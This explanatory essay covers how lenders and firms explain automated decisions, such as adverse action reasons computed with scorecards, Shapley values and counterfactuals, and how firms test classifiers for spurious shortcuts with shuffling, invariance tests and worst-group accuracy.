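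The applicant's case partly supports Krishnan. A recruiter who reread the CV would see six years of continuous work and could overturn the rejection without knowing anything about the model. An explanation might achieve less than that rereading. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes being told why a decision was made from being able to challenge whether it was right. In its example, a borrower learns that she had too little credit history and too much debt for her income, but she still may not have what she needs to contest the refusal. Similarly, a letter that mentioned a gap would be of limited use to the applicant if the chain had nobody to read the reply.

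But suppose the gap is real, and the applicant spent those 14 months caring for a parent. A second recruiter who follows the same policy will reject them again. Comparing the results for men and women might reveal a pattern, but it would not tell this applicant what to dispute. They can object that caring for a parent is no sign of unreliability only if they know that the gap counted against them. Krishnan's alternatives work well for errors of fact and differences between groups, but poorly for disagreements about whether a reason is good.

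Krishnan's alternatives also leave out how having to explain decisions affects the firm. A lender that has to print absurd reasons has a motive to check its model. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure generally gives organisations an incentive to understand and validate their systems. The chain could find the misread dates with an audit, but it has less incentive to commission one if it never has to give reasons.

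### Should people make the refusals?

Scott Robbins (2019) argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision itself and the harm it can do, whoever or whatever makes it. A film recommendation needs no explanation, even if it comes from an opaque model. For decisions that do need one, Robbins argues that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable. But if we know that, we can write them down as ordinary rules and do not need machine learning. On this view, firms should not use opaque models for such decisions.

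People can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones, so the catch is less serious than it looks. The chain may not know how to weigh six years of shop work against a diploma, and a model might learn this from data, but anyone can see that a misread date should not count.

Buijsman proposes a compromise, using the example of a health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues. AI software scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those that score highly enough. The rest go to employees, who decide without help from the AI. Nobody needs to contest a payment, and every refusal comes from an employee who can explain it.

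This works for insurance because paying one claim does not normally prevent the insurer from paying another, but the chain has only 50 interviews to offer. If its tool fills 40 of them with high scorers, the other 960 applicants must compete for the remaining ten, so the tool has in effect already rejected most of them. A recruiter would need 48 hours to read their CVs at three minutes each. The applicant with the misread date would have a better chance than before, since a person would now see the six years of work, but most of the others would still be rejected, with a truthful explanation from a recruiter who had only ten interviews to offer.

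## How are the reasons for a single decision computed?

To find the reasons for a refusal, a lender usually compares the applicant with other people and works out which differences counted most against the applicant. The calculation is easiest to follow with a points scorecard, a type of model lenders have used for decades. A scorecard gives the applicant points for each of a few factors and adds them up, and the lender approves anyone whose total reaches the cut-off. More points mean less risk, the reverse of the default score in the earlier loan example.

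*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how developers calculate the points. They sort each factor into bands, such as ranges of credit card use, measure how common each band is among people who defaulted compared with people who repaid, and multiply this measure by a weight from a logistic regression.

In the invented scorecard below, the cut-off is 170 and the applicant has 130 points. The figures in brackets show how far the applicant falls short of each comparison.

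| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 72 (12) | 95 (35) | 110 (50) |
| Use of available credit | 35 | 45 (10) | 50 (15) | 80 (45) |
| Length of history | 20 | 40 (20) | 42 (22) | 55 (35) |
| Recent enquiries | 15 | 17 (2) | 18 (3) | 20 (5) |
| Total | 130 | 174 (44) | 205 (75) | 265 (135) |

### Compared with whom?

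Under the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or furthest below the average of all applicants. This applicant lost the most on length of history (20 points) when compared with people who only just passed, but on payment record (35 points) when compared with all applicants. In this example, people who only just pass have mediocre payment records, so the applicant's record is close to theirs.

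The choice makes little difference for this applicant. A lender that gives two reasons would name the same two either way, and one that always gives four would name everything, including enquiries that lowered the score by two or three points. The choice matters more when a model has 50 features and the letter lists only four.

*Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab drew up with a group of large banks, describes how some lenders instead measure how far the applicant fell below the maximum for each factor, so that the reasons stay the same when the lender moves its cut-off. On that measure, use of available credit ranks second instead of third. The commentary accepts other methods only if their results are "substantially similar" to those of one of its two comparisons, but it does not define "substantially similar".

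Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing applicants with people near the cut-off. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. The notice should also help applicants see where they fell short of qualifying, and comparing them with an outstanding borrower is a poor way to show this. According to FinRegLab, many lenders instead compare refused applicants with all approved ones, including excellent borrowers, while others use everyone who applied.

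### Shapley values

A scorecard keeps each factor's points separate, but many models compute one score from all the features together, so the lender needs a rule for dividing the gap among the features. The most popular rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, shows how to apply it to credit refusals.

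The calculation starts with the record of a reference person whom the lender would approve. The software replaces that person's values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, and notes how the score changes at each step. By the end, the changes add up to the whole gap between the two people. A feature's share may depend on when its turn came, so the software repeats the exercise for every possible order and takes the average:

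φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here φₖ is the Shapley value of feature k, and K is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain k, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's score for a mixed record that has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference person's values for the rest. The second bracket is the effect of replacing feature k once the features in S have been replaced. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before k.

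The scorecard's four factors can be replaced in 24 different orders. If the reference person has the average points of people just above the cut-off, replacing their length of history with the applicant's lowers the total by 20 in every order. The Shapley value for length of history is therefore −20, which is the gap in the table with a minus sign.

The same holds for any additive model, meaning one whose score is a sum g₁(x₁) + … + g_K(x_K) with a separate term for each feature. The second bracket then equals gₖ(applicant) − gₖ(reference) for every S, and the first brackets add up to 1, so the Shapley value is the difference between the two people's points for that feature. Averaging over many reference people gives the applicant's points minus the reference people's average, as in the commentary's two methods.

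### Boosted trees

Many lenders now use boosted trees, such as those built with XGBoost. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no tests, so the effect of one feature can depend on another. Heavy credit use might count against someone with a short credit history but hardly matter for someone with a long one. The order in which the two features are replaced then affects how much of the change is attributed to each, and the Shapley value divides their joint effect between them.

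Shanklin and colleagues give an example that uses the log-odds of default, as the earlier loan formula did. A short history and heavy credit use together add 4 to an applicant's total, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. When the factors are added one at a time, whichever of short history and heavy use comes later is assigned the full 4, so each gets 2 on average across all orders. A lender that gives two reasons would therefore name late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit use or the history would lower the total by 4, more than correcting either of the stated reasons. If the credit use figure was a clerical error, the lender's letter would not prompt the applicant to check it.

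Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a flaw. If a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the Shapley ranking is right only if "principal reasons" means the features with the largest shares of the gap, and Regulation B does not settle whether it does. So when features interact, two lenders with the same model and reference group could honestly give different reasons.

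The formula also takes a lot of computation, because each extra feature doubles the number of mixed records. With 20 features it needs about a million, and with 50 it needs more than a quadrillion. FinRegLab reports that lenders often use SHAP, an open-source library of methods for estimating Shapley values, including one designed for trees. Some methods save time by sampling the orders and the reference people. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this sampling adds randomness to the explanation of a single decision, and that changing the reference data changes the quantity the software is estimating.

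Another drawback of trees is that their scores jump. A tree might separate incomes of $29,999 and $30,001 but treat all incomes from $30,001 to $40,000 alike. Nair and colleagues argue that a lender cannot justify such a rule to a refused applicant who is almost identical to an approved one. They concede that the jumps may be small when a model combines many trees. Their objection also applies to traditional scorecards that sort people into bands.

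### Features that overlap

Credit data contain many features that measure nearly the same thing, so some of the mixed records are impossible. For example, credit card utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. If the software replaces only the balance, the three values become inconsistent, and the model's score for that record may be meaningless. Nair and colleagues recommend treating strongly correlated features as one feature and replacing them together.

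Overlapping features can also keep other reasons out of an explanation. In an example from FinRegLab, the four largest Shapley values for a refused applicant (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15) all belong to counts of late card payments. High utilisation, large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy come next, so a letter with four reasons would include none of them. To avoid this, lenders commonly assign each feature to a broader reason and add up the values for each reason. Late payments then score 0.7 and count as one reason, leaving room for the other three. The online lender Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes a similar procedure.

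FinRegLab argues that the values of related features can be added up because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the sum generally differs from the value the software would give the group if it treated it as one feature. For example, a model might deduct 30 points from people who have late payments on both bank cards and store cards and also a short history. If these are three separate features, each is assigned 10 points, so late payments total 20. If late payments are a single feature, they and the short history are assigned 15 each. Adding up the values also doesn't fix the problem of absurd mixed records, because the software has already used those records to compute the values.

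Scoring related features separately or as a group may make little difference in practice. Nair and colleagues did both for two refused applicants in a simulated credit card data set. For one applicant, the three measures of late payment total 4.55 when scored separately and 4.48 when scored as a group. For the other, the two counts of enquiries total 1.20 separately and 1.17 as a group. The leading reasons come in the same order either way. Two applicants are not much evidence, but any lender can run this comparison on its own model.

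Grouping features into categories gives the lender some influence over which reason ranks first, since a broad enough category could rank first for almost every applicant. A reason like "poor credit history" might be accurate but too broad to help the applicant spot an error. The list of printable reasons also needs an entry for every feature, and Earnest's list allegedly didn't have one for each.

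### How much the reference group matters

Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much the reasons computed from boosted trees depend on whom an applicant is compared with. They simulated five sets of 300,000 credit records in which they knew each person's true risk, trained a model on each set, and sorted the features into six groups. They then explained 400 refusals per set by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They chose these 50 in two ways, first at random and then by picking those whom the model's trees treated most like the applicant.

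Switching between the two versions changed the top reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the same reference people but replacing the trained model with the true formula for risk changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of reference people affected the stated reasons far more than the model's errors did.

One applicant, chosen because the change was unusually large, had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly chosen people also used 53% of their credit on average, so compared with them, credit cards contributed −0.07 units of log-odds, while late payments contributed 1.87. The similar people all had late payments too, but used only 27% of their credit. Compared with them, the contribution of late payments fell to 0.61 and that of credit cards rose to 1.14.

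Both groups scored just above the cut-off, so a lender could argue that either fits the commentary's first method. The argument is weaker for the group chosen for resembling the refused applicant, because the commentary refers to the average among applicants near the cut-off and does not mention selecting by similarity. In the procedure FinRegLab describes, the lender selects the group while developing the model, so it has less room to pick convenient reasons for a particular case.

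FinRegLab also describes a check on the finished list of reasons. The lender takes a refused applicant, replaces all the features behind one reason with those of a very good applicant, and recomputes the score. The score should improve, and the reason should drop down the list. The lender can do the same for reasons left out of the letter, to see whether any would have improved the score more. This would expose the problem in the example from Shanklin and colleagues, where correcting the unlisted credit use helps more than correcting the late payments. The check still depends on whom the refused applicant is compared with, since the replacement values come from a very good applicant rather than one who only just passed.

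### Searching for the smallest change

Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing up the gap. The software looks for the record closest to the applicant's that the lender would have approved:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 170

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is a changed version of it, and d measures the size of the change. The search should include only records that a real person could have.

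The applicant in the scorecard example is 40 points short. Recent enquiries can add at most 5 points and length of history at most 35, so neither is enough alone. A perfect payment record would add 50, but old late payments can take years to disappear from a credit report. Paying down card balances is more promising because it could raise the points for use of available credit from 35 to the maximum of 80, bringing the total to 175, which is enough for approval.

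That factor ranked third in both of the commentary's comparisons. The average person in either group gets only 45 or 50 of the 80 points for it, so the applicant is not far behind. The rankings measure how far the applicant is from an average person rather than from approval, which is what the search measures.

The smallest change depends on how the developer defines d. Suppose the band below the maximum is worth 70 points. An applicant who reached it would have a total of 165, and could gain the last 5 points by waiting until the recent enquiries no longer counted. Whether this is a smaller change than paying down more debt depends on how many months of waiting equal $1,000, and applicants will differ about that. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) quotes a warning from Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations, that the smallest change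 "may not always be the most helpful".

Recourse requires more than a target. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) notes that researchers distinguish between telling people where they need to get to and how to get there. If the applicant opened a new card and moved half the debt onto it, their credit use would improve, but they could lose 10 points elsewhere for the new enquiry and the new account, which would leave them at 165. To recommend an action, the lender has to know how it would affect all the features. Even a good recommendation can fail if the lender raises its cut-off before the applicant returns.

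### Reasons without recourse

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often the usual lists of reasons include a feature that a refused applicant could change to get approved. They trained models on three public credit data sets and listed the four features with the highest SHAP values for each refused applicant. They then tried every change to each feature on its own, except changes that nobody could make, such as getting younger. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of these changes that would reverse the refusal.

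On HELOC, a data set on home equity credit lines, 77.3% of the lists for a logistic regression and 82.3% of those for boosted trees contained no feature that could reverse the decision on its own. The table gives the results for all three data sets as percentages of refused applicants.

| Data and model | No change could reverse the refusal | Changing one feature could | The SHAP list included such a feature |
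|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 22.7% |
| HELOC, boosted trees | 53.1% | 25.3% | 17.7% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 11.8% | 68.2% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 53.2% |
| Give Me Credit, boosted trees | 11.5% | 76.0% | 56.7% |

SHAP accounts for only part of the poor HELOC results. For most refused applicants, no single change would have reversed the refusal, so no list could have included one. Among applicants for whom such a change existed, the SHAP list included it for about 55% with logistic regression and 70% with boosted trees. The German results are much worse, because such a change existed for most people and the lists almost never included it, but that data set covers only 1,000 people.

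A feature that fails this test may still be useful. Changing it together with another listed feature might reverse the decision, and applicants can correct a wrongly recorded age even though they can't change their real age. The test is lenient in other ways, because it counts a change as possible no matter how much effort it would take.

The first column is more troubling. For more than half of the people whom the boosted trees refused on HELOC, no change within the limits that Cheon and colleagues set would have led to approval. A letter that cited their credit use would wrongly imply that they could have been approved by changing it.

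A list of features can also mislead people about whether to raise or lower each one. In a more detailed version of the Give Me Credit data, the model would have approved one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 only if that income had fallen by at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit, and the model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%.

Developers can prevent many such oddities with a monotonic constraint, which makes the predicted risk only rise or only fall as a feature increases. This need not make the model less accurate. On Nair and colleagues' simulated data, a constrained neural network had a test AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained one. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. But the constraint does not suit every feature, since very low and very high amounts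 of existing credit can both be signs of risk.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing the features with the highest responsiveness scores instead of the highest SHAP values, and withholding explanations from people who could do nothing to reverse their refusal. A US lender could not do this in its adverse action notices, because it must disclose every principal reason, including those the applicant cannot change. It could add the responsive features as a separate list, and use the test before launch to find out how many people its model would refuse no matter what they did.

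### Exact reasons from interpretable models

An additive model can use curves instead of straight lines and still let a lender read the reasons directly. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular type that uses boosted trees to learn a separate curve for each feature. The score is the sum of the curves, so the reasons are simple gaps, as with the scorecard. Some versions add interactions between features, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that these can produce patterns that make no financial sense.

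Post hoc methods differ in how much they approximate. Some lenders used to build a second, simpler model that imitated the first and then explain the imitation. FinRegLab reports that practitioners now widely consider this too inaccurate for adverse action notices. LIME, another common method, fits a simple linear model to the area around one applicant. Nair and colleagues object that this fails when the approved reference person is far from the applicant. Shapley values are computed from the lender's own model, and the computation can be exact if there are few enough groups of features. With six groups, Sudjianto and Burakov needed only 64 scores per reference person.

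The arithmetic can therefore be exact for a complex model too. The advantage of a purely additive model is that it has no joint effects, so nobody has to choose a rule for dividing them. The lender still has to choose a reference group, and the scorecard showed that that choice alone can change the top reason.

Rudin, who argued for interpretable models in a 2019 journal article, expects lenders to lose little accuracy by using them. The argument is roughly that if very different models fit the same data about equally well, as D'Amour and colleagues found, some of them are probably simple enough to read. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box and criticizes most developers for never trying to build an alternative.

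### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Recent measurements on credit data mostly show that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. On the German credit data, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) compared an interpretable model with a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and boosted trees. All three were between 75.5% and 76.5% accurate. The data cover 1,000 people, so one percentage point is at most ten people, and this test could not have detected a modest difference.

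*XNNTab* (2025) covers more data sets and reports the macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. On the data set labelled CR, apparently credit data, boosted trees scored 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701. On another, labelled CH, they scored 0.750 and 0.601. But a neural network that the paper presents as interpretable scored 0.752 on CH, so interpretability itself doesn't explain logistic regression's low score there. Some banks require their developers to build a traditional model as a benchmark for a complex one. If that benchmark is always a logistic regression, the bank may overestimate how much performance it would lose by using an interpretable model.

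It is unclear how readable such a network is. The network builds new features from the original ones, and somebody has to work out what those new features mean before a lender could print them in a letter.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a clearer advantage for the black box, which had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would rank about 17 more correctly. A large lender might well pay for that improvement. The paper also built a predictor from the black box's explanations and found it nearly as accurate as the black box, which it counts in favour of combining a complex model with post hoc explanations. However, good predictions across many cases do not guarantee that the four reasons in one person's letter are the right ones.

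Choosing an interpretable model can lengthen training as well as reduce accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. The extra computing time is probably a minor expense for a lender that trains a model a few times a year.

On this evidence, a lender should at least build a good interpretable model before deciding that it needs a black box. But it should not expect an interpretable model to give applicants recourse. Cheon and colleagues trained an interpretable logistic regression on HELOC, and for 59% of the people it refused, no single change would have got them the loan.

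## How can a firm test whether a classifier relies on relevant features?

Before a firm can test whether its classifier relies on relevant features, someone has to decide which features are relevant. The firm can't determine this from the training data alone. In the bank's records, capital letters and mentions of stolen money both predict urgency, so someone who understands complaints has to decide which is relevant.

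Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang surveyed machine learning research on spurious correlations in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024) and found very few papers that relied on this definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold on new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it would do harm. All four objections apply to a model that diagnosed pneumonia from the position of a metal token that hospital technicians place on patients before an X-ray. In other cases the objections conflict. For example, Retorio's software responded to a bookshelf in an applicant's video, which is irrelevant to personality, but human recruiters may respond to it too.

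The causal definition would be too strict for most firms. A missed credit card payment doesn't usually cause a mortgage default; a shortage of money causes both. A lender can still reasonably treat missed payments as relevant, because they reflect the borrower finances it wants to assess, and that link should hold for borrowers everywhere.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on what the firm wants the classifier to do, so the manager responsible for the decisions should write that down. For example, the firm might want to find complaints where the customer will lose money if it waits, or complaints that its staff would mark urgent. If staff tend to open angry-looking letters first, the use of capitals is relevant to the second goal but not to the first. Customers and regulators can still dispute the manager's choice.

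### Prediction, relevance and law

A firm should ask separately whether a feature predicts the outcome, whether its link to the outcome is relevant to the task, and whether the firm may lawfully use it.

Suppose borrowers in one postcode defaulted twice as often as others over the past five years because a car factory had closed there. The postcode predicts default in the lender's data. But the closure has little bearing on whether someone who moved there last month and works elsewhere will default, and the link will weaken as the area recovers, so the link is not relevant to assessing a borrower.

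Whether the lender may use the postcode depends on where it operates and why it chose the feature. Regulation B no longer includes an effects test, so a US lender doesn't breach it merely because a postcode rule disproportionately disadvantages Black applicants. But Mondaq's legal commentary *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to continue disparate-impact analysis, because a mortgage lender could still face liability under the Fair Housing Act for using the postcode.

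A feature can also be relevant but unlawful to use. A serious illness may well reduce somebody's ability to repay a loan, but the EU's consumer credit directive prohibits lenders from using health data.

None of this establishes whether the model uses the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) examined a standard data set of sentence pairs used to test whether models can recognise contradictions and valid inferences. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high as for other pairs. Yet neither of the two language models they trained on these data relied on the pattern, so a check of the data alone would have wrongly suggested that they did.

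### Listing the features in advance

The firm should list the features it considers relevant and irrelevant before it sees any test results. Otherwise it can too easily justify whatever the model uses. For the complaints classifier, the bank might write that a mention of stolen money should raise the score, and that capitals, the name of the office and the length of the letter should make no difference. Angry language is harder to categorize, and the bank should debate it at this stage.

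People will not think of every pattern, so Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model suggest some. The model read training texts without their labels and wrote each suggestion as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for a word like "never". Their software then kept the patterns that were associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.

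They tried this on a large collection of online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. The patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that its creators had marked by hand, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler method, which looked for single words associated with a label, found ten insults and none of the identity groups. But a pattern has to fit into a line of code, so searching for patterns cannot find shortcuts such as topic or style. Some of the patterns found will also be relevant features. An insult, for example, predicts toxicity because it is part of what makes a comment toxic.

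### Removing a feature

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to take the feature away. With data in a table, testers often shuffle it instead. They redistribute the values in one column at random among the cases and run the model again without retraining it:

shuffling importance = accuracy before shuffling − accuracy after shuffling

The model that marks a complaint urgent if it is in capitals correctly labels about 95% of the original office's complaints, half of which are urgent. Shuffling the capitals among the complaints removes their correlation with urgency and lowers accuracy to about 50%, so the importance of capitals is 45 percentage points. Shuffling the mentions of stolen money changes none of the model's decisions, so their importance is zero.

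Shuffling one feature at a time can miss a shortcut that appears in several features at once. Suppose the office's software always adds a reference number and a footer to the complaints it prints in capitals, and the model labels a complaint urgent if it has at least two of these three features. Shuffling any one of them changes no labels, because the other two are still either both present or both absent, so all three get an importance of zero even though the model uses nothing else. If the testers shuffle the three columns together, so that each complaint gets all three values from another complaint, accuracy again falls by 45 points. Features that tend to occur together should therefore also be shuffled as a group.

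Deleting a column and retraining the model shows whether a new model could do without the feature, not whether the original model relies on it. In the example, a model retrained without the capitals would do just as well by using the footer.

Testers can delete a word from a text and see how the score changes. This works for a single decision as well as for the whole model, but the deletion often leaves a sentence that nobody would write.

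### An experiment with financial news

Buckmann and Hill used word deletion to check whether their text classifier relied on the right words. They worked with sentences from financial news that annotators had labelled positive, negative or neutral.

Their classifier has two parts. A small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, converts the sentence and a question about its sentiment into 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. A logistic regression, penalised to discourage large weights, then predicts the label from these numbers.

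With so many numbers and so few training sentences, some of the numbers will match the labels by coincidence. If there are two classes with n sentences each, the expected number that separate the classes perfectly by luck is

4,096 × 2(n!)² / (2n)!

This is about 2.4 for seven sentences per class and 0.04 for ten. Imperfect coincidences are much more common. Buckmann and Hill attribute the classifier's good performance mainly to strong correlations among the 4,096 numbers, which mean the regression doesn't have to pick out a few good ones. For the experiment on explanations, they compressed the embedding into 10 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between sentences as possible. They trained each model on 30 sentences, about ten per class.

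The regression draws a boundary between classes, called the classification surface, and a sentence's distance from it indicates how firmly the model assigns the sentence to a class. They defined a word's importance as the change in this distance when they deleted the word:

importance of a word = distance of the full sentence − distance without the word

Suppose "Profit rose sharply" lies 2.0 units on the positive side of the boundary. Without "rose" the distance is 0.5, and without "sharply" it is 1.7. A word's importance is the drop in distance when it is removed, so "rose" has an importance of 1.5 and "sharply" 0.3. Buckmann and Hill also rescaled the importances so that they had the same spread in every sentence.

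To test whether the model relied on relevant words, two annotators independently marked the positive and negative words and phrases in 15 positive and 15 negative sentences. They then compared the first annotator's marks with the model's importance scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation for single words was 0.31.

They suspected that ungrammatical deletions were part of the problem. Words that neither of them had marked often had small positive or negative importances, words next to an important word seemed to gain some importance from it, and results near the ends of sentences were odd. So they used a parser, a program that identifies grammatical units, to delete whole phrases and leave grammatical sentences. The rank correlation rose to 0.66.

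The importances were fairly stable. Models trained on different random sets of 30 sentences gave similar importances to the most important words, and on average these were close to the importances from models trained on 200 sentences. Deleting phrases instead of words increased the variation between models by about 30%. Stability is useful to a firm that retrains its model regularly, but it does not rule out a shortcut. If urgent complaints are in capitals in every training sample, every model will learn to use the capitals, and the explanations will be stable despite the shortcut.

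The correlation of 0.66 is hard to judge because Buckmann and Hill give no corresponding figure for how well the two annotators agreed with each other, and 30 sentences are a small sample. They also caution that the phrase-level results are hard to interpret, since some shortened sentences make no sense or are no longer about the original topic. The rank correlation of 0.31 may understate agreement on the words that matter, because it also counts the meaningless ordering of words that the annotator left unmarked.

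Agreement with people is also more direct evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful. If the model and the annotator disagree about a word, the model may be using a shortcut, the deletion may have distorted the sentence, or the annotator may have missed something. In one sentence the model treated "compared" as negative, which neither annotator had done, and Buckmann and Hill counted this as the model outperforming the annotators. They may be right, but reports of rising profits also compare one year with another, so the word could equally just have happened to occur in bad news in the training data. Deleting it cannot settle which explanation is correct, but a firm could find out by rewriting good and bad news with and without the word.

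The experiment is still a useful template for a firm, because it is cheap to run and somebody marks the relevant words by hand. A firm could improve on it by having people who did not build the model mark the words before anyone sees the importance scores. It could also plant a known shortcut in some training sentences and check whether the explanation method finds it.

In late 2023, Buckmann and Hill's method outperformed GPT-4 on most of 17 classification tasks once it was trained on 60 to 75 examples per class. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this comparison no longer helps a firm choose between a small model and a current large one.

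### Changing only what should not matter

An invariance test changes a feature that should make no difference, keeps everything else the same and counts how many decisions change:

flip rate = decisions that changed / cases tested

Suppose a lender takes 1,000 applications with names typed in capitals, retypes the names normally and runs its model again. Sixty decisions change, 30 from right to wrong and 30 the other way. Accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate (the share of decisions that change) is 6%, and 60 people's loans depended on how they had typed their names. The lender can measure the flip rate without knowing who repaid, so it can include people it refused.

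A low flip rate does not show that a classifier relies on relevant features, because a classifier that labels every complaint urgent has a flip rate of zero. The bank should also change relevant features and check that the score moves in the right direction. For instance, removing the mention of stolen money from an urgent complaint should lower its urgency score. The flip rate can also be low because another feature stands in for the one that was changed. A lender that changes an applicant's postcode but leaves the name of the local branch may see no flips, even if its model penalises everyone from that area.

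Removing a pattern from a sentence without changing its meaning is harder than retyping a name. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model make the smallest edit that would remove the pattern. Code then checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the correct label had not changed. If an edit failed a check, the first model tried again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits and found that the label was still correct in 94.

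They measured how much each edit lowered the probability the classifier gave to the label associated with the pattern. This measure is more sensitive than a flip rate because a probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the decision. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they had selected from the sentence pairs, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining, relied on six. A firm that replaces one model with another therefore has to repeat the tests, even if the training data stay the same.

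In film reviews, by contrast, Ravuru and Srivastava found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns they could test, although words of praise predicted the label well. They see this as a successful check on their method, because such words are relevant to the task. But the test shows only that the classifier did not depend on particular words, since an edit that preserves a review's meaning has to replace one word of praise with another. It would be worrying if removing all the praise made no difference.

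Edits also tend to change more than one thing. Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several patterns from a text at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributed.

### The worst group

Edited data are artificial, so a firm should also test its model on real cases where the shortcut would give the wrong label, such as urgent complaints in ordinary type. Testers group the cases by label and shortcut and calculate the model's accuracy on each group. The lowest figure is the worst-group accuracy, which *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, uses as its main measure. The average-group accuracy is the mean of the figures, so small groups count as much as large ones.

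Here are invented results for 1,000 complaints:

| Group | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, capitals | 480 | 470 | 97.9% |
| Urgent, ordinary type | 20 | 6 | 30.0% |
| Not urgent, capitals | 20 | 8 | 40.0% |
| Not urgent, ordinary type | 480 | 476 | 99.2% |
| All complaints | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

The overall accuracy is 96%, but the average-group accuracy is 67% and the worst-group accuracy is 30%. Once the office changes its software, all urgent complaints will be in the worst group.

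In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained image classifiers on data with strong shortcuts. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) One classifier was trained to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differed in colour. In the training data, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The classifier was right on 99% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance, but on a balanced test set its accuracy for the group it classified worst was 9.2%.

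The groups that matter most are usually the smallest, so the results for them are imprecise. Buckmann and Hill calculate that if a classifier gets 75% of 25 cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is 36 percentage points wide. With 250 cases it is still 11 points wide. In the invented table, two more correct answers would raise the worst-group accuracy from 30% to 40%. The bank should look for more urgent complaints in ordinary type instead of drawing a larger random sample, because only 2% of that sample would be of this kind.

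### Repairing a model

The easiest fix is to remove the shortcut from the model's inputs. The bank can convert every complaint to lower case before classifying it, and a lender can delete the postcode column. Both should then retrain their models and test whether the new models rely on another feature that carries the same information.

Some shortcuts are harder to delete, such as the colours of a tissue image or the overlap between two sentences. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting an image classifier that already relies on one:

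- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer of the model, on a small set with equally many images from every group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole model and gives more weight to the groups on which it does badly.
- P-ClArC looks for a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalises the model during further training for responding to that direction.
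- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the model changes its answer. A teacher, which can be a person or another model, then judges whether the correct answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label.

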